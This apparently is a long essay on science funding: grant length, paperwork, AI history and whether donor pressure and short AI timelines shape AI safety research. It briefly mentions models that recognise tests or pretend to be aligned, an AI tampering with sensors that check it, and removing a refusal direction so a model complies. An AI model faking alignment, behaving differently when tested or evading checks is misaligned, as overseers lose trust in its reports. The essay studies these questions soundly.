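By this formula, a $500,000 grant to spend within three years is worth about the same as a $405,000 grant to spend within six. On average, professors would give up about $57,000, or 7%, of a $780,000 grant to have one more year to spend it.

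Scientists may still value security. In the survey, a longer grant only gave professors more time to spend a fixed sum, but longer grants usually come with more money, about $500,000 for each additional year in the American grants that Myers and Tham examined. Most professors also have a university salary, and those in the survey already had an average of about $430,000 in guaranteed research funding for the next five years. A researcher who lives on a one-year grant might answer very differently.

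Only 3.3% of the professors Myers and Tham contacted completed the survey, and people don't always do what they say they would. But Myers and Tham could hardly have studied real grants instead, because funders have tried so few designs. Less than 1.5% of the American grants they examined lasted more than six years and were smaller than $1 million. A mathematician with few expenses might most want a small, long grant, but there is very little evidence on what such grants do. In a paper for Brookings (2023), Azoulay suggested four randomised trials that the NIH could run to test whether changes to its review process would encourage more risk-taking.

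### What funders give up to offer longer grants

The NIH has tried something close to the trade in the survey. In 2015 its National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS) introduced the Maximizing Investigators' Research Award (MIRA), which supports a scientist's whole laboratory instead of a single project. The award usually lasts five years, according to NIGMS's *Maximizing Investigators' Research Award (MIRA) (R35)*. Scientists get more freedom and spend less time on applications, but they receive less money. The average cut is about 12%, according to *NIH funds more long-term grants*, an article from the Association of American Medical Colleges.

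Some scientists were happy with the exchange, while others feared having to lay off staff. The Good Science Project, which campaigns for better science funding, reports unpublished NIH data from 2022 in which scientists on the award had slightly more papers and citations than comparable scientists with R01s. Myers and Tham predicted that a change of this size would affect research strategy by about one percentage point. A small improvement in output is consistent with that prediction, though the scientists who chose the award may also have been different to begin with.

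A funder that promises money for longer can start fewer new projects, at least for a while. Suppose it has $5 million a year and starts five grants every year, each paying $200,000 a year for five years. If it decides to pay new grants in full at the start, its older grants will still take $4 million in the first year. That leaves $1 million, enough for one new grant instead of five. It can start one more each year after that, getting back to five in the fifth year.

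The number of researchers who won R01 grants from the NIH fell from 7,720 in 2024 to 5,885 in the 2025 fiscal year. AONL's *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025* reports that NIH leaders partly blamed a new policy of paying for multiyear grants in a lump sum. For scientists within ten years of their graduate degree, the success rate fell from 26% to 19%, partly because more of them applied.

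Long grants also protect researchers only if the funder honors them. In early 2025 the NIH unexpectedly ended 2,291 active grants and withdrew $2.45 billion, according to *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers' demographic groups* (2026). Scientists who had planned five years of work around a five-year grant were more exposed to the cuts than those who had planned one year at a time.

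Even a short gap in funding can harm research. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (2024) examines how delays of 30 days or more in R01 renewals affect the careers of laboratory staff. Myers and Tham cite research showing that such gaps make it harder for laboratories to keep skilled people. A funder that can't afford longer grants could still decide on renewals several months before the money runs out.

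### What reports cost

The length of a grant doesn't determine how often researchers must report. HHMI's scientists had long appointments but met every year to criticise each other's work. A funder could also make one-year grants and never ask for a report.

The best-known figures on paperwork come from the Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of US government agencies and research institutions that tries to reduce it. According to a National Academies presentation, scientists in the partnership's first two surveys spent 42.3% of their research time on administrative requirements. In a third survey, in 2018, the figure was about 44%.

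The 2012 total covers much more than progress reports, because the Federal Demonstration Partnership also asked about the committees that approve experiments on people and animals. Theorists don't experiment on animals, so that paperwork doesn't apply to them. The scientists were also estimating their own time, and most of those invited didn't reply. People who resent paperwork had the most reason to answer. The response rate was 26% in 2012. It was also 26% for the first survey, for which Rockwell (2009), in *The FDP Faculty Burden Survey*, counts 6,081 replies from 23,325 invitations.

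Short grants can take up more time than reports do, because each one needs a new application. Say an application takes four weeks and an annual report two. Over three years, a researcher on one-year grants spends 18 weeks on applications and reports, while one with a three-year grant and annual reports spends 10. Abolishing the reports but keeping the one-year grants would only reduce the 18 weeks to 12. If only one in three applications succeeds, the totals rise to 42 weeks with one-year grants and 18 with a three-year grant.

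Adam Tickell led a review of research bureaucracy for the British government, and its final report came out in 2022. One of the review's principles was that paperwork should be proportionate to the size and risk of the grant. By that standard, a $50,000 grant shouldn't require the same annual report as a $5 million one.

There is little evidence that reports change what scientists study, rather than just how much time they have to study it. The surveys measure hours, so a scientist who spent two weeks on a report and then carried on as before would give the same answer as one who spent the same time but dropped a project that would have looked bad in the report.

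Some indirect evidence comes from the NIH's own laboratories, whose scientists don't have to apply for grants. *Comparing the outputs of intramural and extramural grants funded by National Institutes of Health* compares 1,594 projects in those laboratories with 97,054 grants to outside scientists between 2009 and 2019. Per dollar, the outside scientists produced more papers and citations, while the NIH's own scientists produced more research that influenced later clinical work. This would be expected if outside scientists concentrate on what universities and grant panels count. But the two groups also differ in employers, colleagues and access to patients, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reporting.

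Less competition for money doesn't always lead to more original work. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024), a review of the research, notes that competitively funded papers appear to be more novel than papers with block funding, which an institution receives as a lump sum and divides itself. The review also cautions that some of the studies it discusses can't establish cause and effect.

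What scientists must report may matter more than how often they must report it. HHMI's scientists published an average of 29 papers in the five years after their appointment but could submit only five for renewal. Minor papers beyond those five don't help with renewal, so scientists have less reason to split one good result into several publications. Nobody has tested this rule separately from the other features of HHMI's funding, but a funder could adopt it at almost no cost.

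### Two episodes from the history of AI

AI research has had both patient and impatient funders. In the 1960s the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) supported AI laboratories with few conditions. It gave MIT $2.2 million in 1963 and about $3 million a year for the rest of the decade. J. C. R. Licklider, who started the programme, believed in funding people rather than projects, much as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute does.

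In late 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Department of Defense from paying for research without a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function. Congress relaxed the wording a year later, but ARPA continued to move towards projects with defined uses. One was a five-year speech-understanding programme that began in 1971 and aimed for a system that could handle 1,000 words. Harpy, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, met that target in 1976, but it only understood sentences that followed a narrow set of patterns. ARPA had hoped for something more practical and didn't continue the programme, which had cost about $3 million a year. Some statistical methods that researchers tried during those years later became the basis of commercial speech recognition.

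Britain's Science Research Council cut its support for AI research after a single review. It had asked James Lighthill, a mathematician from outside the field, to assess AI, and it published his report in 1973. Lighthill found that the field had fallen far short of its promises. He argued that methods that worked on toy problems would fail on real ones because the number of possibilities to search grows explosively. After the cuts, AI research continued at only a few British universities. Large-scale public funding returned in 1983 with the Alvey programme, which spent about £350 million on computing, including AI.

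These cuts are an uncertain example of what impatience does to science, though people often cite them as one. Lighthill was largely right about the methods of his day, which needed far more computing power than anyone had. Some of the money may have done more good elsewhere, and nobody knows what the British laboratories would have discovered with another ten years of support.

The favourite example among supporters of long-term funding is the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR). In 2004, when most AI researchers preferred other methods, it approved a programme on neural networks, systems of simple connected units that learn from examples. Geoffrey Hinton led the programme, whose members included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. It reportedly cost less than half a million dollars a year at first, and much of the money paid for researchers to meet. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students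 won a major image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up. Neural networks soon dominated the field, and Hinton, LeCun and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

CIFAR's programme was an excellent investment, but like Karnofsky's examples of successful philanthropy, it can't show that patient funding usually succeeds. If funders patiently backed 100 unfashionable programmes, each with a 2% chance of a spectacular success, the chance of at least one success would be 87%. With a 20% chance each, at least one success would be almost certain. There would probably be a famous example in either case, although the second set of programmes would be ten times as good an investment.

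It is also unclear how much of the success CIFAR caused. Its members had other grants and university salaries. The 2012 result depended on graphics chips that companies developed for video games and on a huge collection of labelled photographs that other researchers assembled. Without CIFAR, neural networks might have become dominant a few years later, or at about the same time.

Long-term funding has also led to well-known disappointments. In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project, which spent about $400 million over ten years on computers designed for logical reasoning. The project trained many researchers, but the computer industry pursued other designs.

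A short grant also funded one famous success. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. Azoulay and colleagues recount that the reviewers thought the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, was almost certain to fail and advised him to drop it. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway and had strong results within four years. The NIH renewed the grant in 1984, and Capecchi shared a Nobel Prize in 2007. He later wrote that his NIH funding would have ended abruptly without strong data in time, and nobody knows how many scientists took the same risk and lost their laboratories.

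## Have demands for quick results changed AI safety research?

Some researchers on short grants say they have changed how they work, but it is much harder to show that donors have changed the direction of the whole field. The best-known argument that the field has gone wrong is *The Field of AI Alignment*, published in December 2024 by the theorist John Wentworth. He compares most safety researchers to a drunk man who lost his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see better there. He thinks most of the field has chosen problems because they are easy rather than because human survival depends on solving them, which he calls streetlighting.

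### How a field could drift towards easy problems

Wentworth's main explanation is selection. He imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob, who each get a short grant or a place on a training programme. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and a person judges who is right. After a few months Alice understands why her problem is so hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves to AI governance. Bob has some simple but tangible results, so he carries on. Funders keep paying him because they can easily see that he has produced something, even though it is very hard to measure whether his work makes humanity safer.

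Demands for quick results could change a field even if no researcher changes their mind. Suppose 50 researchers work on easier problems and 50 on harder ones, and that each year 80% of the first group and 20% of the second produce enough results to continue. After one year, 40 of the 50 remaining researchers work on easier problems. After two years, 32 of the remaining 34 do, or 94%. Newcomers would then learn mostly from people who work on easier problems, and would probably choose similar ones.

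The example doesn't show that the change is bad. If none of the 48 people who left the harder problems would have made progress on them, the field has avoided a lot of wasted effort. Wentworth accepts that under his model the easy problems could be the right ones.

Donors also play only a small part in his story. Alice gives up of her own accord, and Wentworth mentions her losing her funding only as another possible ending. A third researcher, Carol, realises that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She can't see how to begin on that problem, so she turns to an easier one and justifies the choice afterwards. Wentworth also suggests that the head of an AI company who wants to build powerful systems quickly will adopt the ideas of whichever safety thinker seems to allow it.

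Wentworth mostly blames recruitment. He thinks student clubs linked to effective altruism have mainly brought in typical science undergraduates, while the hardest problems need roughly the technical knowledge of a physicist with a doctorate. A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment*, writing from the perspective of the training programme MATS, disputed this, saying that only about 20% of participants in its last four or so programmes had been undergraduates and about half of those it accepted were working professionals. These figures weaken his account of who enters the field, but they don't show whether those people can solve the problems he cares about.

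### What researchers say about short grants

The most direct evidence of pressure from funders comes from other replies to the same post. One researcher thought almost all junior researchers had an incentive to "paper grind" for longer than they should. In this researcher's view, one good paper was worth having because it demonstrated ability and helped with later applications. But the researcher kept chasing papers after that, and reported that they would have stopped sooner without short grants that required visible progress.

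Another commenter recalled that five years earlier, people would say more openly that the real problems were too difficult and that they had to eat, so they would look for money to do something vaguely related to AI safety. A third commenter had worked on the hard problems for months at a time without funding and had burned out each time.

A commenter who defended MATS agreed that new researchers shouldn't have to write highly competitive grant applications so early. The commenter wanted some of them to have one or two years to explore without the pressure of six-month grants.

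These accounts fit Manso's prediction that people choose safer projects when an early failure ends their funding. But they come from a handful of people who chose to comment on a post about this problem, and most concern beginners. An established researcher with savings or a university post may feel much less pressure.

Another commenter suggested that funders could choose between projects without waiting for results. Funders would ask forecasters how much MIRI will like a piece of research in five years, then fund work with above-average forecasts. This would be useful only to funders who trust MIRI's taste in research.

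### The case against more theory

Several replies argued that researchers had good reasons to leave theory. One later reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* considered much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting to be correct prioritisation, because a slightly less important problem can be the better choice if it is far easier to make progress on. The reviewer thought 80% of the post amounted to a complaint that other researchers' taste differed from Wentworth's.

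The strongest objection is that untested theory can drift. One commenter under the same post called agent foundations "a castle in the clouds" and argued that the field's biggest mistake was waiting too long to experiment on real systems. Some early theory assumed that an AI had unlimited computing power, or that a sharp boundary separated its decisions from the outside world. A reply noted that mainstream machine learning makes similar assumptions, and that agent foundations researchers were the ones trying to drop that boundary. This is a fair defence of simplified models, but it doesn't show that any particular model describes a real system, and researchers will struggle to find out without experiments.

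Patience can also keep people working on the wrong problem. Another commenter guessed that sticking with failed agendas had been as big a problem as streetlighting. Theorists disagree about which parts of alignment are hard. Paul Christiano published 27 disagreements with a list by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders. They can't both be right, so a funder who gave every theorist ten years of security would be paying some of them to pursue mistaken ideas.

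The history of AI offers some support for experiments. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an older essay, argues that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from trial and error and intuition, so progress in making it safe probably will too. In 2017 Yann LeCun made a broader version of the point, which a commenter quoted in reply to Wentworth, noting that the telescope came before the theory of optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. Engineers could study an exploded boiler and build a better one, but theorists such as Wentworth worry about AI systems whose first serious failure might be impossible to detect or recover from.

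Experiments have also produced knowledge that people can use. For example, researchers claimed that one direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses harmful requests. If so, removing that direction should make the model comply, and Google DeepMind cites this as the kind of prediction that can test an explanation. To stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from recognising tests, Anthropic weakened a signal it had found using a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Both results concern existing models and may not hold for very different ones.

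Wentworth's position is narrower than his post suggests. One critic argued that work that looks shallow can turn out to be a first step, as in the study of language models, where many academics paid little attention to early papers that later proved important. Wentworth replied that he had no objection to a field in which 90% of the work was poor, only to one in which the poor work was the most popular. He also said that if the field had about ten times as long as it seemed to have, interpretability might be on track to solve the core problems. Since he doesn't object to experiments in general, counting theoretical and empirical papers wouldn't show whether he is right.

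### What the 2024 grants show

Donors' grants might show whether they have pushed the field towards quick results. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, a 2024 forum post, found that 68% of the $28 million Open Philanthropy had given to technical AI safety that year went to evaluations and benchmarks. Its author spent a few hours on the analysis, excluding policy work from the grants database and sorting the remaining grants by subject, in most cases by name alone. The author warns that there are definitely errors.

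The forum post's total was also incomplete, since it relied on some figures projected to the end of the year. According to Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, its technical team spent roughly $25 million on benchmarks for AI agents, more than the $19 million the post implies for evaluations of every kind.

Other technical grants fell sharply over the same period:

| Year | Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grants, excluding evaluations |
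|---|---|
| 2022 | $62.1 million |
| 2023 | $43.4 million |
| 2024 (projected) | $10.8 million |

Other grants fell by $51 million, or 83%, in two years. Open Philanthropy spent about half that amount on benchmarks in 2024, so even if it had spent nothing on evaluations in 2022, a shift to evaluations could explain at most about half of the fall. The figures also combine theory with interpretability, training and other work, so they don't show whether theory did worse than the rest.

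Most of the evaluation grants came from one call for proposals on benchmarks, so their high share shows what Open Philanthropy wanted to fund that year but not why. It may have liked the prospect of quick, countable results, and it may also have thought that governments and companies urgently needed better tests. Open Philanthropy reported that the American and British governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using some of the benchmarks.

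The forum post makes a different complaint from Wentworth's. It argues that Open Philanthropy was spending too little on work with an immediate benefit. It classes evaluations, along with training and forecasting, as "investment", meaning work that pays off through its effect on the future, rather than as direct attempts to make today's systems safer. Its author feared that evaluations would show when dangerous systems had arrived without stopping anyone from building them.

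The 2024 figures are a poor guide to 2025, when the technical team's grants came to over five times the forum post's total for 2024. In its 2025 call for proposals, Coefficient Giving still favoured experiments on language models, but it also included a group of topics called "Trust from first principles" and named techniques that could scale to superintelligence as one of its two motivations.

The 2026 grant of up to $160 million to Resolution could by itself reverse the pattern of 2024, depending on how much of it pays for theory. To find out whether evaluations have kept their share, someone would have to classify the grants from 2025 and 2026 in the same way, preferably by reading the proposals. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, an attempt to list the field's active agendas, was also meant to show funders what others had already funded and how much they had spent, but it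 notes that this "proves to be hard".

### How a two-year test ranks research

Funders often ask whether a problem is tractable, and the answer depends heavily on how long they are willing to wait. In *Expert Survey*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists to rate 105 areas of technical research. Of the 515 people they invited, 53 rated at least one area.

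The specialists scored each area from 1 to 5 on importance and tractability. Importance meant whether solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. Tractability meant whether another $10 million over two years would bring "significant, measurable advancements". O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average scores to rank the areas by "promise".

This definition of tractability can exclude slow work, because an area scores badly if it needs more than two years or if nobody can measure its progress. The table shows the effect on four areas.

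| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| Measuring cyber threats from advanced AI | 4.25 | 4.25 | 18.06 |
| Understanding how language models reason, and its limits | 5.00 | 3.50 | 17.50 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 | 3.25 | 13.81 |

Understanding how models reason would tie for first on importance alone, but it came 12th on promise. The specialists considered eliciting latent knowledge, Alice's problem, as important as measuring cyber threats, but measuring cyber threats came ninth and eliciting latent knowledge didn't reach the top 15.

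O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their definition puts slow research at a disadvantage. They chose it to help funders and policymakers who had to spend money soon. They also published a separate list of important areas with low tractability for anyone willing to make longer bets. A funder who used only the main ranking would miss those areas.

But the two-year test didn't mainly exclude theory. Six of the ten largest gaps between importance and tractability were in cybersecurity and infrastructure, such as controlling access to models, which scored 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. This work is practical, but it may need far more than $10 million. Traditional machine learning theory, such as the study of why very large networks work as well as they do, ranked near the bottom, and the specialists considered it less directly useful for preventing large-scale harm. A longer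 deadline might therefore help security engineers more than theorists.

The ratings are also based on very few opinions. Three people rated the importance of understanding how models reason, four rated its tractability, and eight rated eliciting latent knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues had to leave out 29 areas with too few ratings. Because the answers were anonymous, they also couldn't check whether people favoured their own subjects. The survey shows how a deadline can change a ranking, but it is weak evidence about which areas deserve money, and it can't show that any funder chose grants this way.

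### A change of direction without outside donors

In late 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks, in favour of the practical tests that Nanda recommends. The team doesn't depend on charitable grants, so its change of direction is a useful test of whether donors cause this kind of shift.

Google DeepMind gave two main reasons. First, recent models show behaviour that earlier ones didn't, such as recognising tests or pretending to be aligned, and researchers have become better at training models to misbehave so they can study the results. Second, the team was disappointed by how little progress ambitious interpretability had made. One obstacle is self-repair. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts compensate, which makes it hard to tell what the disabled part was doing.

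The team also wanted its work to be useful within about ten years, and gave extra weight to the next two to five years in case powerful AI came soon. It aims to spend only two weeks on an exploratory project before looking for a practical test of what it has found, and recommends moving on if there isn't one. The researchers set this deadline themselves, and it is much shorter than any AI safety donor is likely to set.

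This kind of change can therefore happen without donor pressure, though such pressure may still matter elsewhere. Company researchers have their own pressures, since they need computing power and the support of managers, who may prefer work that helps with the next model. One commenter on Google DeepMind's announcement suggested that the new approach suited a large company particularly well because it had goals that were fairly easy to explain and tests that could be relevant and impressive.

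Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the older ambition within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, speaking only for himself. He compared superficial methods to debugging a program by printing occasional messages, which can mislead the programmer. Full understanding would be more like using a proper debugger, which can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. He also argued that a safety method is more likely to keep working on future systems, or at least to fail with some warning, if people know why it works.

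Gao agreed with DeepMind that research needs feedback, but thought ambitious interpretability already had it. Researchers explain a behaviour by identifying a circuit, a small set of parts of the model that together produce it. They can test this explanation by disrupting everything outside the circuit and seeing whether the behaviour survives. A well-known circuit from 2022 contained more than two dozen attention heads, with over 1,500 channels in total. Gao and his colleagues have since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He acknowledges that the comparison isn't quite fair, because they trained new models to be easier to understand instead of explaining existing ones.

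Gao also described an incentive problem that has little to do with donors. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding, so researchers use weaker tests. A researcher who adopts a slightly stricter test may work much harder for a result that looks no more impressive than an earlier paper's, and few people want to publish that. He proposes that the field give more credit for rigour. A longer grant wouldn't solve this if other researchers still preferred the more impressive-looking paper.

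One reply to Gao argued that no person could hold enough detail to understand a large model fully. The commenter also questioned why the work should be called ambitious if its goal was only to find more reliable answers than simple methods give, but still wanted the field to include most of it, since it might produce new tools and apply to very different AI systems. DeepMind also called full reverse-engineering one bet among several and didn't want it to stop. The disagreement is mostly about what the next researcher should do and how to judge the work. DeepMind wants to judge ambitious projects by their performance on practical tasks, whereas Gao would also count progress on tests of understanding.

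That choice could have the same effect as a donor's preference for quick results. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* points out that interpretability methods have drawbacks that simpler methods avoid. A team that keeps only what beats the simpler methods on today's tasks may drop work that was slowly improving its understanding. A critic of Google DeepMind's approach argued that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important discoveries will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans that would work within ten years. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. Both can be true, and the right balance depends on how often slow work succeeds, which nobody has measured.

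### Telling the causes apart

Safety research could have become more practical for at least five reasons, and most of them could operate at once.

| Possible cause | Evidence so far | What would help to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure from donors | Researchers' accounts of short grants | Whether people with secure salaries changed subject less often than people on short grants |
| Better models to study | DeepMind's reasons for its change of direction | Whether researchers changed subject soon after new behaviours appeared, however they were funded |
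| Hiring by AI companies | A complaint that an introductory course prepares people for company jobs | Whether newcomers choose subjects in which companies have recently advertised jobs |
| A shortage of theorists | Fewer people entering a line of work that MIRI had abandoned, according to one commenter's account of its influence | How many theorists apply for grants, and how many of them funders reject |
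| Real differences in promise | Failed tests of sparse autoencoders and doubts about theory | Ratings of projects at the start and ten years later, from experts who disagree with each other |

The complaint about hiring concerns BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI safety. A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* said that BlueDot had dropped its module on agent foundations and seemed to be steering people towards experimental work at AI companies. The remark about MIRI is also an impression. It came from someone MIRI had once supported, who thought many people took MIRI's admission of defeat to mean that every similar approach was doomed.

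It is hard to tell a shortage of theorists from a shortage of money for them. A physics doctoral student commented under the same post that they wanted to work on alignment and would happily be an underpaid assistant to someone with grand theoretical ambitions. Their only lead was applying to MATS, which they feared would mean streetlighting. A funder who received no application from this student might conclude that there were no theorists to fund, and the student might conclude that there was no money for theory. Records of rejected applications would miss people like this student, so a researcher would also need to survey those who had considered applying.

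The most useful test of donor pressure would be to compare researchers on short grants with researchers on permanent salaries. Suppose that over five years the share doing practical work rises from 30% to 60% in the first group and from 30% to 50% in the second. Better models and real differences in how promising each kind of research is should affect both groups, so they could explain about 20 percentage points of the rise in each. Short grants might explain the other 10 points in the first group. If both groups changed by the same amount, donors would probably not be the main cause.

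Even a clear difference could mislead, because cautious people may be more likely to look for permanent jobs, and companies put their own pressure on employees. A large funder could get a better answer by choosing its grantees first, then randomly assigning each one either one or three years of support. It could record what each person planned to study, then check a few years later who had switched to something easier to demonstrate.

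## Does fast AI progress make slow research a poor investment?

Giving researchers more time only helps if they finish before their work is needed. AI timelines, or estimates of when AI will reach a given level of ability, grew shorter during 2026, and some forecasters now expect AI to outperform the best human researchers within about a year. A funder who believes these forecasts has a reason other than impatience to prefer quick projects.

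### What waiting costs

Suppose that each year brings a 15% chance that the research will come too late, perhaps because a company has already released the system it was meant to make safe. A three-year project then has a 61% chance of finishing in time (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85), and a ten-year project has a 20% chance. If both cost the same, the ten-year project's results would have to be about three times as valuable for it to be the better choice.

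AI labour could also speed up the slow project. If it cuts the ten years to five, the project keeps 44% of its value and only has to be 1.4 times as valuable as the three-year project to match it. If the funder sees an even chance of this speedup and otherwise expects none, the slow project keeps 32% of its value on average.

This is a good argument for short projects, but it assumes that the danger is the same every year, which isn't always true. If the chance of being too late were 30% a year for three years and 5% a year after that, a three-year project would keep 34% of its value and a ten-year one 24%. The short project would lose most of its advantage because both projects would have to get through the same three dangerous years.

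The argument also assumes that a project is worth nothing until it ends. Slow agendas such as Wentworth's may be useful before then. At the original 15% rate, a ten-year project keeps 30% of its total value if a quarter of that value is available after three years.

### Handing unfinished research to AI

In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025), Vladimir Nesov questioned whether people need to finish the research at all. AI systems may take over much of alignment research before anyone builds far more powerful ones, and people could use an unfinished agenda to tell them what to work on. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AI's judgement about which problems matter. Nesov therefore thought it reasonable, even if powerful AI arrives soon, to work on theory that people alone couldn't make useful for decades.

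How much human research adds depends on how it combines with the AI's work. Suppose an agenda needs ten years of human work, AI researchers arrive in two years, and one year then remains before it is too late. If people work on the agenda until the AI researchers arrive, the AI researchers must be at least eight times as fast as people to finish it. At ten times human speed, they could finish it without the earlier work. The human work therefore makes a difference only if the AI researchers are at least eight but less than ten times as fast as people.

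*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, a forum post, contrasts this additive model with one in which people's understanding multiplies what AI can do, because somebody has to direct the AI researchers and recognise good work. If two years of preparation doubled the AI's useful speed in the example, people's work would change the outcome at any speed between four and ten. The case for slow research today is much stronger if the multiplicative model is right.

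In reply to Nesov, Nikola Jurkovic pointed out that somebody has to choose to give the agenda to the AI. If company leaders don't respect a line of research, their AI workforce probably won't pursue it, so researchers should work on their credibility and on explaining why their approach would help. Wentworth disagreed, arguing that outsiders will be able to use models nearly as good as the best. Others replied that companies might keep their best models private, or use most of their computing power for their own research.

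Whoever is right, research that may be handed over to AI is more useful if others can continue it. If a theorist keeps the important ideas in their head, an AI will have very little to start from. A funder could ask each year for a written account of the open problems, the approaches that failed and what a solution would have to achieve. A team can write this even if it has no findings, and it would also help a new human colleague.

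Another commenter, Charbel-Raphaël, thought short timelines still made long-horizon research about ten times less useful. In the 15% example, a ten-year project loses four-fifths of its value; a tenfold reduction would require an annual risk of about 21%. He also argued that the money could go to more urgent work, that theorists have an obvious motive for liking Nesov's argument, and that a flawed agenda could entrench bad ideas in the AI researchers who receive it.

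The danger of misleading the AI matters most when a funder has little confidence in the agenda. If such agendas have a 10% chance of being sound, the AI will receive, on average, nine flawed ones for every sound one. Handing them over then does net harm if a flawed agenda does more than a ninth as much harm as a sound one does good. People could reduce this risk by giving the AI several rival agendas and asking it to look for mistakes in each, but they would still need a way to tell whether its criticisms were right.

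The closest thing to a test of Nesov's claim is an experiment by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They gave teams of five AI agents up to 48 hours to correct one fault in a small language model, such as deception or flattery. The agents proposed training methods, tried them and saw how the model scored on several benchmarks. The agents reduced all ten faults in the study, and the improvements carried over to benchmarks they hadn't seen. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the experimenters paid human researchers $150 an hour.

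Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. On all seven faults for which people proposed ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one, though the people couldn't test and revise their ideas as the agents could. The experimenters then started 30 new runs, each from one of the human ideas. These did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

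This is evidence against the view that AI agents need human guidance to do research, at least on problems with good benchmarks. It is much weaker evidence about theory. The people had at most eight hours to develop their methods, while Nesov had in mind agendas that researchers have worked on for years. All the agents had also read a survey of earlier research, so even those that chose their own direction were building on human work.

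### Which problems suit a handover

Chen and colleagues chose faults that existing benchmarks could measure. Carlsmith had warned in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that hard-to-evaluate research may also be hard to automate. Researchers developed this point further in 2026.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones that have no clear test of success. People can still judge some fuzzy tasks reliably, such as whether a photograph contains a bus. The dangerous ones are those that people systematically misjudge, which may include deciding what an experiment on a weak model implies about a much stronger one. If an AI is trained to win human approval on such tasks, its remaining mistakes will mainly be ones that people don't notice.

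In most sciences, later work exposes errors of this kind. Most 19th-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible ether, until experiments and Einstein's theory led them to abandon the idea. Alignment researchers may not get the same chance to correct a mistake, because they could discover it only when a dangerous system is released.

Bowkis and colleagues also worry about how people would combine the results. Suppose AI researchers produce ten papers that all report good news about a new system, and each was twice as likely to do so if the system were safe than if it were not. Together the papers would favour safety by about 1,000 to 1 if they were independent, but might favour it by little more than 2 to 1 if they all relied on the same doubtful assumption. A reader who missed the shared assumption would be far too confident, even if the papers contained no other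 mistakes.

They compare the people overseeing advanced AI researchers to a funding body judging the results of a grant. A handover would therefore pass funders' current measurement problem on to people at AI companies, who would have far more research to judge and less time to judge it.

Mathematics is easier to check and may change rapidly. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reported in November 2026 that a mathematician at Anthropic had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. The original proof had over 17 million lines, written in a language that lets software check each step. It passed an outside specialist's technical checks, but mathematicians hadn't yet absorbed the result, and the institute that offers a prize for it hadn't accepted it. If the proof holds up, theorists may soon be able to find out very quickly whether a well-defined conjecture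 is true, but not whether it matters for safety.

*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) divides alignment research into four kinds of work and forecasts how soon AI will automate each.

| Kind of work | Example | Africa's forecast in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a specified task | Running a standard set of tests on a new model | Nearly full automation of most tasks within 6 to 12 months |
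| Open-ended work within a field | Finding a new way to prove something | Large gains for good researchers, perhaps later in theory than in experiments |
| Turning a vague worry into a precise question | Defining deceptive alignment exactly enough to test for it | Some help with ideas, but no big change within 18 months |
| Choosing a direction | Deciding whether an agenda is worth pursuing | Probably the last to change |

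Africa concludes that funders should shift from paying mainly for the first kind of work to supporting the second and third. This reverses part of the case for short projects, because AI may soon do well-specified technical work for a few dollars. A quick project is still worth funding if somebody needs the answer now, but otherwise waiting may be cheaper.

The forecast could easily be wrong. Africa admits there is little quantitative evidence on how well AI can turn vague worries into precise questions, and he relies partly on private conversations with researchers. He also expects sudden jumps in ability, and better ways of checking claims about alignment could make this work much easier to automate.

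A reply to the forum post on additive and multiplicative research suggests starting with slow projects on methods for overseeing AI researchers, on very conceptual or political problems where AI will struggle to speed up progress, and on problems that a few years of effort could make easy for AI to continue. Slow research has the clearest purpose in the last case, because the project can succeed without being finished. Theorists only have to get far enough to state a problem whose solution somebody could check. Resolution, which plans to automate part of its theoretical research, may provide an early test of how far that is.

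Theory may also gain less than experiments from having many AI agents work at once. A thousand agents can run a thousand separate experiments in a day, but if each step in an argument depends on the one before, most of the agents will have to wait.

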